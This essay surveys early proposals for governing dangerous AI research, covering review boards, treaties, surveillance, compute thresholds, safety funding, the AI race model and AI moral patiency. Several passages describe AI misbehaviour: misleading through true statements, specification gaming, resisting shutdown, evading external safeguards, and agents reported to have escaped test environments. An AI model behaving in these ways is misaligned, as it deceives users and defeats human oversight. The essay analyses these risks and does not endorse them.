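Some researchers are trying to revive the use of proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin argued that a program should be allowed to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. She thinks progress in software verification and large language models makes this approach worth revisiting, and that it could lead to new ways of organizing self-improving systems.

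The idea is close to the 2012 grand challenge, but it can avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem if the aims are modest. Suppose a program may rewrite its method of sorting a list, provided it proves that the new method always returns the same items in the right order. People choose the property and trust the proof checker in advance, and the program may not alter either. The program never has to prove that its own logic is sound. However, this requires part of the system to stay fixed, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about machines that could redesign all of themselves.

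Human welfare is also harder to specify than sorting. A proof shows only that a system has the property somebody wrote down. MIRI gave the example of a programmer who might translate the rule "don't deceive" as "don't communicate information you believe to be false". An AI could provably obey this while misleading people through omissions and literally true statements. Similarly, an AI trained to produce smiling faces on camera might find ways to do so without making people happy.

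MIRI therefore wanted research on formal validation, which means checking whether engineers are verifying the right property. A mistake at this stage would be especially serious in the grand challenge. If the first version had a subtly wrong goal and every upgrade provably preserved it, each proof would pass inspection, but the thousandth version would still have the wrong goal and far more power to pursue it.

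## Who would have enforced limits on dangerous research?

Somebody with legal power would have had to impose the limits, because neither a review board modeled on IRBs nor a proof that one AGI was safe could have stopped a private laboratory from building a dangerous one. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected suggestions about who that should be in their survey, published as a report in 2013 and in a journal version dated 2015. It is the period's fullest list of proposals, covering steps for society to take, outside restraints on an AGI, and designs meant to make one safe from within.

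Most of the regulatory proposals in the survey were brief. Bill Hibbard wanted international rules to ensure that AGIs valued people's long-term well-being, but gave little detail. Daley called for a government panel on AGI. James Hughes thought governments should treat AGI like earlier technologies, with state agencies responsible for it domestically and countries cooperating internationally.

Hughes had plenty of precedents, since the United States has agencies for railroads, aviation and broadcasting. But it created them after people were using the technology and could see what went wrong. If Yampolskiy and Fox were right that the first bad AGI might leave no chance to correct the mistake, an agency created that way would have come too late.

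### Posner's board and Calo's commission

Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, had set out his stricter plan for a federal board in the 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Scientists in dangerous fields would have to submit their projects to the board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, Posner concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that he thought a dedicated effort on AGI could wait while people gathered more information.

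He wanted to assess these dangers by comparing costs and benefits, and the accelerators show how difficult that is. Before a new collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a particle that could set off a chain reaction and turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Brookhaven's assessors tried to put an upper limit on the chance, partly by considering that the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Parson reports that they arrived at 1 in 500,000 a year, but that different assumptions gave 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion.

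With six billion people on Earth, the highest of these limits allows an average of 120,000 deaths a year, and the lowest allows about one death every 80 years. A board could have defended almost any decision with figures like these. It would have had even less evidence for decisions about AGI, because there was no equivalent of the Moon to examine. Parson agreed that Posner's four risks deserved more attention, but found his method underdeveloped and inconsistently applied.

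Congress also had little reason to create the board. In a review of *Catastrophe*, Joseph St. Cyr (2006) summarized Posner's explanation that politicians find it hard to support precautions against a loss that will probably never happen. Researchers hesitate to reveal small risks of catastrophe when doing so might hold back their work. Libertarians also disliked the plan. Mises Daily complained that Posner had a "statist solution" for every catastrophe, including a federal agency to weigh each scientific project.

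Congress later took a much smaller step with a 2022 law that requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). The assessment could help a board like Posner's decide what to worry about, but it covers risks in general and gives nobody the power to stop a project.

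*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings paper by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal body with no enforcement powers. Calo worried that governments knew too little about the technology. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, the road safety agency lacked the expertise to examine the software and had to ask NASA. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking, and the state had to repeal and rewrite the definition.

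Calo wanted a small commission of engineers and legal experts to advise other agencies, legislators and courts, and to fund basic research in robotics. He thought general enforcement would be "deeply inadvisable" so early, and he opposed any default rule against using robots in particular settings. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that such a body would remain advisory, given the history of earlier agencies. Calo lent that doubt some support by describing his commission as the kernel of an agency that could eventually regulate robotics "in earnest".

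The commission could not have stopped anyone from building an AGI, but it would have given the government some people who understood the technology. Posner's board would have needed them to make sensible decisions.

### Wilson's treaty

A national board could also have driven research abroad. The American physicist Richard Seed, who hoped to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to work in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used this case to argue for a treaty that would bind every country. He wanted it to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together, since he expected them to overlap, and to allow for dangers nobody had yet thought of. Of the three, he considered only bioengineering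 an immediate threat. Sotala and Yampolskiy called his plan possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI up to that time.

The treaty relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that people may or must act against a serious hazard before they are certain of it. Treaties apply the principle with varying force. The UN climate convention only advises states not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while the convention on trade in endangered species requires them, when in doubt, to act in the best interest of the species. Wilson wanted a binding duty of this kind.

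He proposed a body of experts to decide when the duty applied. It would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of the public, chosen partly for regional balance. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk was unacceptable, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until there was more research. Anyone who wanted to continue would then have to rebut the concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of the treaty gives the threshold as a "reasonable level of concern".

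Wilson's proposal would have shifted the burden of proof. Posner's board would have had to find a project too dangerous before forbidding it, whereas Wilson's experts would have needed only enough evidence to justify worry. Because that threshold was so low, the choice of experts would have mattered at least as much as it did for Posner's board.

Wilson recognized that nobody could estimate the danger of some technologies. For these, he suggested that the experts should identify steps to guard against the worst outcome, and that states should take them if the cost was modest. His example was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons. Yampolskiy and Fox expected a superintelligence to get around any safeguards people added from outside, which suggests that Wilson had thought less about AI than about viruses.

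The expert body would have had powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could demand permits, ban products, set safety rules for laboratories and punish violators even if they had caused no harm. A majority or two-thirds of the member states could overrule the experts or change the treaty for every member, as already happens under the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

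States would also have to regulate their scientists, in private companies as well as in publicly funded laboratories. Wilson did not trust researchers to assess their own work. He pointed out that the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had judged the safety of their new collider themselves, and that outsiders' legal challenges had failed. He wanted scientists to take training in the catastrophic risks of their field and follow a code of conduct, enforced by national bodies modeled on American bar associations. Lawyers in the United States have to belong to their state's association, which can punish them for misconduct and requires them to report serious misconduct by colleagues. An AI researcher would similarly have to report an employer who ignored a danger.

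Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to inspectors. States would allow only as many of these laboratories as regulators could oversee, and would pay for serious damage if they regulated the laboratories badly.

Another group of experts would review sensitive publications. In 2011 scientists had engineered a bird flu virus that spread easily among ferrets, and an American advisory board recommended that the details not be made public, but it could not enforce this. Wilson wanted a body that could make authors remove dangerous details, which it would do instead of suppressing whole papers. This at least outlines an answer to the question the British roboticists had left open about what researchers should publish. It would be harder to apply to AI than to a virus, because a reviewer would have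 to recognize which step in a general method for training machines was dangerous.

Someone would also have had to get the treaty written. Wilson and Baum (2013) considered possible hosts for it in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. Only a country or certain UN bodies could put the subject before the UN General Assembly. The World Health Organization had produced just one treaty, on tobacco, and was short of money. The OECD had good scientific standing but only 34 members. Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best, but admitted that governments had "treaty fatigue" and that it might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe before they acted.

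Some lawyers have since argued that states already have the duty that Wilson wanted to create. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) consider precaution a general principle of international law and conclude that the human right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, without a body of experts each government is left to decide for itself what precaution requires.

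### Catching a violator

Every country that could build an AGI would have had to accept the limits, since a single one that stayed out might cause a catastrophe. Limits in some countries might also encourage the others to hurry. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that states had found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and opponents of AI regulation often drew the same comparison. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how far the nuclear comparison holds.

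Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute returned to the question with Armstrong (2011). They thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. Other states can deter a new nuclear power, which limits the danger it poses to them. But a state that develops an AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts everyone at risk just by developing it, whether from an accident or from the military power it would gain.

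They also thought such an agreement would be harder to enforce. A bomb program needs rare materials and large, specialized equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member state. Other countries can also impose sanctions on a state that secretly builds a bomb, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too powerful for sanctions to matter.

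This last point depends on how fast AI improves. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and Britain followed three years later. If AI improved only steadily, a lead of that length might give little more advantage than it did then, and rivals could still punish a country that cheated. Shulman and Armstrong's argument applies to a world in which a lead of a few months amounts to many generations of technology. James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, thought a country losing such a race might launch a nuclear attack to avoid coming second, and that most countries would break a treaty if they could do so undetected.

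Shulman suggested that AI might help enforce the treaty. Machine inspectors that could report only violations could be given unlimited access to a country's secrets. Early AI systems could also search intercepted communications for signs of a hidden project. But each government would have to be sure that the inspector was reporting honestly and had no secret loyalty to whoever built it, so a version of the safety problem would have to be solved first.

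Monitoring on this scale would have taken away much of people's privacy. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it ethically problematic and did not believe the public would accept it for the sake of AGI alone. Mark Walker warned that people would sabotage a system that intruded too far, and proposed that cameras automatically remove private details such as faces. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this could work, because researchers had repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Others hoped to balance the authorities' power by letting citizens record them in return.

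How much surveillance a treaty would need depended on whether anyone could build an AGI in secret. Several writers thought this would be much easier than hiding a nuclear program, and Yampolskiy could imagine someone doing it in a garage. But in their survey, he and Sotala pointed out that advanced research tends to need large investments, which less intrusive monitoring might detect. The survey's view has been more accurate so far, because companies train the most capable models in enormous data centers.

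Two of the more radical ideas in the survey also concerned hardware. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. Gwern Branwen observed that progress in chips depended on a small number of very expensive factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate.

Enforcement might also have come too late. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments would not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone, and that AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the closest thing to such a moment. European legislators then added rules for the most powerful models to a law they were already drafting, but regulators could not impose fines under those rules until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

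Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation", though they did not know which kind would work best. They noted that countries had successfully cooperated to regulate many technologies, and they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst things that could happen. They rejected proposals to give up AGI entirely. Supporters cited Japan, which abandoned firearms in the 1600s, but Japan later took them up again and fought in the Second World War. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no general-purpose technology comparable to AGI that people had given up permanently.

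Their support for regulation was reasonable, but it rested more on how bad a race would be than on evidence that anyone could enforce the rules.

### The law in 2026

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy also predicted that governments would regulate some uses of AI, such as high-speed trading, but probably not basic research. The main laws on advanced AI have followed that pattern. Neither the European Union nor California requires researchers to get permission before starting a project.

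The EU's AI Act is the closest to Wilson's treaty, because it gives one authority power over companies that sell AI in 27 countries. Companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

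But the Act exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The early proposals concentrated on this period, when the danger was expected to begin. The exemption may soon affect enforcement. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments, and some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing.

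California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers some dangers before a model is released. The law protects employees who report serious dangers but, unlike Wilson's code, does not require them to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

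Posner proposed a board that could forbid dangerous research, but the US government has no such power. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials would see a model only after its developer had built it and possibly begun using it internally. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would go much further than Posner's board by outlawing superintelligence, but it has not become law.

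### Counting operations

Goertzel and Pitt had objected that nobody could define AGI clearly enough to regulate it. The laws in Europe and California largely avoid this problem by setting thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

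A company can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and an inspector can check whether the estimate is plausible. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. One chip would need about 800 years to reach the European threshold, but 10,000 chips would reach it in a month. A company with that many chips needs a large building, a lot of electricity and a supplier, so it is much easier to find than the skilled researchers with computers that Shulman and Armstrong described.

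The number of operations used in training measures the size of a project but only roughly indicates how dangerous the result will be. The largest version of Google's original transformer took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, some 400,000 times fewer than the European threshold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 and would also have fallen below it. A threshold can cover very large models, but it will miss the small experiments that show other people how to build them.

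A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^25 in a little over three years, so an equally capable model could fall below California's threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training count. Cheaper chips will also push more ordinary models above the threshold, so regulators may face more false alarms as well as more misses.

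The EU has partly allowed for this. A company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as dangerous or change the threshold. The threshold therefore works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Deciding whether those models are dangerous still takes expert judgment, which Yampolskiy and Fox's board would have provided.

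Some of the same ideas have returned at the international level. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of research on regulating advanced AI, treats licensing, pauses, controls on computing and new treaties as established kinds of proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other. The preamble of another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, likewise makes the treaty's stability depend on its members' ability to check one another's compliance.

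Inspectors could enforce a limit on large training runs by monitoring chips and data centers, which makes this part of the plan more practical than anything Shulman and Armstrong could offer in 2011. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict dangerous research, since better methods would otherwise let people do more with less computing. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that dangerous AI work is hard to tell from benign work. Counting operations would not help inspectors enforce the research restrictions, and they would face the same problem of definition that Goertzel and Pitt raised in 2012.

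## Why did some prefer funding safety research to restricting AI?

Several writers concluded that society should fund work on safe AI instead of trying to stop dangerous AI, because limits would be hard to enforce. They feared that restrictions would hold back careful researchers but not careless ones. Grants could also begin at once, without a treaty or an agreed definition of AGI. But these writers disagreed about who should get the money and whether researchers should share their work with everyone.

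### Government grants

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued for public funding of safety research. He was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called on researchers to give up the technologies that could lead to AGI. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity.

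McGinnis expected the oath to fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not believe Joy's forecast. Governments that wanted better weapons would not let their scientists keep it, and companies would pay people well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath could not tell which discoveries would lead to AGI.

He thought laws would do no better, because if the United States alone gave up the research, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he expected a treaty on AI to be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons.

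McGinnis therefore wanted the government to fund "friendly AI". Yudkowsky had introduced the term for advanced AI that acts for people's benefit, but McGinnis asked only that the AI not decide on its own to harm them. He thought the government knew too little to write rules for such a system, or even to define success clearly enough to offer a prize. He proposed that it instead award grants as NIH does, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that promised both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it worked.

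Grants suit this kind of ignorance better than rules do. A review board has to decide whether a project is too dangerous, while a grant panel only has to pick the most promising proposals, and a bad choice usually only wastes some money. But McGinnis wanted to expand the program once it had been shown to "actually advance the goals of friendly AI". That seems hard to show without the clear definition he said was missing.

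He also hoped that friendly AI would help governments judge the risks of other new technologies and that, given a head start, it could help people guard against less friendly machines. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar case for grants and adds that the United States should give green cards, after security vetting, to students admitted to its doctoral programs in computer science.

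McGinnis was less convincing about why the danger was manageable. He argued that people put their own welfare first because evolution favored ancestors who did, and that machines would not have evolved this way. A machine might be indifferent to people, but he considered indifference "much more easily cured" than malice, since programmers could tell it to weigh human values. But Omohundro argued that even a chess robot, which had not evolved, would resist being switched off, and Yudkowsky thought specifying human values was the hard part. If they were right, a small grant program was worth having but would probably not have been enough.

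### Backing several teams

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe another funding plan, which Shane Legg suggested in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. An organisation would act like a venture capitalist, backing promising AGI teams and dropping any that failed to make significant progress. General safety work would continue in the background until one of the teams started to make serious progress, and the organisation would then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. Legg thought the Singularity Institute was relying entirely on one tightly constrained design and would almost certainly fail.

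Backing several designs makes sense when nobody knows which will work. But this organisation would keep funding the teams that made the most progress, so a team that spent half its time on safety might lose its funding to one that spent none. The most intensive safety work would also start late, on a design that nobody had chosen for its safety.

### Building in the open, and early

Because OpenCog was open-source, anyone could read, copy and change its code. Goertzel and Pitt admitted they could not prove this was safer than working in secret, but they thought it probably was. They distrusted any small group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Such a group could also lose control of its AI if a member defected or an outsider seized it by force. They also cited a saying from open-source programming, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," to argue that publishing the code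 would let critics find specific flaws in the design.

The obvious objection to open-source AGI was that terrorists could copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt replied that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because few of them had the skill to turn it into working technology. They conceded that nobody could say how far this lack of skill would protect against misuse. The Singularity Institute helped found OpenCog but later preferred closed development. Bill Hibbard also favored open-source AGI, but with regulation.

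Goertzel and Pitt also wanted people to build AGI soon. Computers and programming tools were improving every year, so the same ideas would produce an AGI faster in 2022 than in 2012. If researchers started while their tools were weak, they would progress slowly enough to study each system and revise their ideas about its ethics before building the next. If they waited, a less scrupulous group might combine powerful hardware with a new idea and build AGI quickly.

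This argument works if hardware improves at the same rate whatever AI researchers do. But early success in AI also attracts investment, including in better chips, which shortens the time Goertzel and Pitt hoped to gain. They also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was a reason to fund projects like theirs.

Goertzel and Pitt did not reject every kind of control. They discussed an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence that would watch the world, forcibly prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI until people understood how to do it safely, and then give up its power. They acknowledged that it might behave unpredictably and that it was unclear how it could come to power ethically. The idea is odd in a paper that doubts governments could restrict AGI, because the Nanny would impose a stricter limit than most governments could, and people would first have to build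 an AGI they could trust.

### Which work should go faster?

Bostrom used the term "differential technological progress" for the general strategy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that review boards and government funding could both serve this strategy, so someone who accepted it did not have to choose between restriction and funding.

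A safe design for AGI needs to arrive before AGI itself. Suppose the safe design is 20 years away and AGI is 18. Funding that brought the design forward by four years and AGI by one would put the design first, at 16 years against 17. If the same funding brought AGI forward by three years, AGI would still come first, at 15 years. McGinnis wanted to fund projects that advanced AI and safety together, so his program could have had either effect.

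It is often hard to predict which effect a piece of research will have. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of better communication networks, which could make an AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach. But if the world is already so connected that an AGI could reach almost anything, further work might mainly make the networks harder to attack. They also saw arguments for and against Goertzel and Pitt's advice to build early, since nobody yet knew which AGI designs were safe to pursue.

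A later example is training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, which helped draw money into the whole field.

### The race model

If several teams try to build AGI at once, each might take risks to finish first. James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argued that a team may reason that if it does not take a risk, somebody else will. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled this problem mathematically.

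Each team has a random capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.6, its only rival has 0.5, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. The leader then stays ahead only if its safety level is below 0.1, which leaves the chance of disaster above 90%. If the leader chooses total safety, its score falls to −0.4, the rival wins and disaster is certain. Even a leader who cares only about avoiding disaster should therefore give up most of its precautions.

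How reckless the rival will be depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster when e is 1.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by the enmity, e, or at 1 if that is lower. In the example the lead is 0.1, so the leader's safety level is 0.1 with an enmity of 1, as before, and 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5. In the second case, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.1 to overtake, which would give it at most a 10% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, there is a 20% chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to the rival. Neither option is worth more than 0.1, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity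 of 0.1, the leader can choose total safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

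Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Here only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, so the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. Without any such information, it has to consider that the rival may be too far ahead or behind for a small cut to matter. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

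### Why both sides could use the model

For supporters of restrictions, the model shows that a team may lose by taking precautions unless its rivals take them too. If an inspector could make both teams in the example adopt total safety, their scores would be −0.4 and −0.5, so the same team would win with no risk of disaster. Limiting the number of teams would usually help as well.

Supporters of funding could answer that research might reduce how much precautions slow a project. If total safety slowed a project half as much, the leader in the example could adopt a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1 without falling behind the same reckless rival. A project with a large lead could be safer still, which supports McGinnis's hope for a friendly AI with a head start. But a publicly funded project that was level with the others would be one more competitor. McGinnis also wanted the United States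 to keep developing robotic weapons, which could increase enmity between countries.

The model has mixed implications for openness. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, merging or agreeing on common aims. But sharing may also reveal how capable each team is, while secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Armstrong's group also recommended steering research towards approaches in which neglecting safety brings little advantage, which is a form of differential technological progress.

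The model leaves out some reasons for caution. For example, a company with a record of accidents may lose customers, and precautions sometimes make a product work better. The model also assumes that each team knows how much risk it is taking, but a team that overestimated its own safety could cause a disaster even without pressure from rivals. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but it shows that funding safety research may not be enough if a team would lose its lead by using the results.

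### The 2015 letter and the first grants

In January 2015, people from both sides of the earlier debate signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the first signatories, along with Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Margaret Boden, who had helped write the British robotics principles. All three founders of DeepMind also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows more than 11,000 signatures.

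A longer document with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), set out research on how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to check that the specification is right, how to protect the system from attackers, and how people can keep control of it once it is running. A robot vacuum cleaner shows why the specification needs checking. If it is told to collect as much dirt as possible, it may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly.

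Russell and colleagues compared research on long-term AI safety to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also warned against confidence that human-level AI was impossible, noting that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Like Sotala and Yampolskiy's asteroid comparison, the insurance argument supports a modest research budget but not a costly ban. On policy, Russell and colleagues asked which measures were worth studying and how to judge them, without choosing between them.

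Russell and colleagues called their work a "natural continuation" of efforts that included the AAAI panel, and they cited the British principles and Calo's plan for a robotics commission. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list for grant applicants, thanks MIRI for its technical agenda and Bostrom for his book *Superintelligence*. It includes questions about confining an AI with software and hardware, a subject Yampolskiy and Fox had also discussed.

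Within days, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grant program, most of it for technical research, according to CSER (2015). The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000. Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…* that expert reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. The teams were to share about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $63,000 per team per year. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge also received a £1 million grant for technical and policy work, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

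Like McGinnis's plan, the program used expert reviewers and started small, but private donors paid for it. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since many research funders work this way.

By 2026 safety research had outgrown grants of this size. The leading AI companies had their own safety researchers, and the British government had an institute that tested models before release. Any funding total for 2025 or 2026 depends heavily on what counts as safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

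The growth of safety research did not end the race. DeepMind's founders signed the letter, and their company kept trying to build AGI. This was consistent with the letter, which had called for more research, not restraint.

### Openness in 2026

Goertzel and Pitt's question about openness now has practical consequences because capable open-weight models are common. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the models and train them further. Many developers don't release the training data, so these models are often less open than OpenCog was.

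Some early arguments for openness have held up well. Outside researchers can experiment on an open-weight model without its developer's permission and check the developer's claims about it. Open models also give people an alternative to the few companies that control the strongest systems, which would matter to anyone who shares Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of small groups.

Their point about finding bugs has held up less well. Programmers can find mistakes in ordinary code by reading it, but researchers have to look for most of a model's flaws through experiments because they can't find them by reading its billions of numbers. Fixing the flaws is also harder, because a developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also train a model further to remove its safeguards.

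The reply about terrorists is also weaker now, because it assumed that turning public knowledge into working technology was difficult. A downloaded model already works, and a capable one can supply some of the skill its user lacks.

Open models could also make the race more dangerous. If a release raised the rival's capability from 0.5 to 0.58 in the earlier example, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.02 without falling behind. A release would do less harm if the leading companies were far ahead of anyone who could use it, or if sharing made them less hostile to one another.

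The case for openness is therefore strongest for models whose worst uses society can tolerate, because outsiders can study them and a mistake is not catastrophic. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people, since nobody can undo its release. Goertzel and Pitt wondered whether there was a useful middle course between secrecy and full openness. One possibility is to keep the weights private but let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Apollo Research has proposed. This preserves some of the benefit of outside criticism, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

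## Did researchers owe anything to the AI systems they built?

Grants, treaties and review boards were ways to protect people, but a few early writers also asked whether an experiment could wrong the AI itself. Yampolskiy and Fox gave this possibility as their second reason for calling some AI research unethical, after the risk of extinction. They thought a general AI modeled on the human mind might feel physical or mental pain. If it could, it would be a moral patient, and "a variety of experiments" on it would be wrong.

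Yampolskiy and Fox did not list those experiments, but one might be confining an AI, which they discussed as a safety measure. Years of confinement might be miserable for a machine that could suffer, but would not harm one that feels nothing. Perhaps for this reason, they wanted researchers to build limited systems that would allow "direct experimentation with non-minds".

### Tools that cannot suffer

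Yampolskiy and Fox mainly answered that nobody should build a machine that could suffer. They argued that an AI would deserve rights only if it had the features that make people moral agents or patients, and they wanted engineers to leave those features out, so that a machine would not feel pain or want freedom or social status. They asked what human goal anyone would serve by refusing to build useful machines that were not persons.

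They also advised against making AIs look very human, because people might then demand rights for machines that felt nothing. They feared that giving machines human-like rights would break the political system, because software is easy to copy. An AI with a vote, for instance, could win an election by copying itself.

The British roboticists had declared that robots are tools. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that a machine could be more than a tool, but wanted engineers to avoid building one that was. Engineers could do this only if they knew which designs can suffer, and in 2012 nobody did. The proposal was also hard to reconcile with their view that law and trade might restrain early machines with humanlike minds, since those are the machines most likely to feel pain.

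Their review board would not have helped much either, because its job was to look for projects that might lead to AGI. A mouse can suffer without being able to do a person's job, so the board might have approved a machine that was no more capable than a mouse but could feel pain.

### Building a person as a medical experiment

*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986) had already based its argument on the comparison with medical research. Michael LaChat, who taught at a Methodist seminary in Ohio, asked whether building a "personal" AI would be an immoral experiment. He meant a machine that could pass the Turing test, and he took passing as evidence that the machine was a person.

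Since the Nazi atrocities, codes of medical ethics had generally put the duty not to harm a subject above the duty to benefit society, and they were especially strict about experiments that do not benefit the subject. LaChat argued that building a person is such an experiment, because there is no existing patient whose condition it could improve. At best the subject gains conscious life, and researchers could not promise that this would outweigh the pain or disabilities of a first attempt. He concluded that the experiment was "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless a stronger reason justified it.

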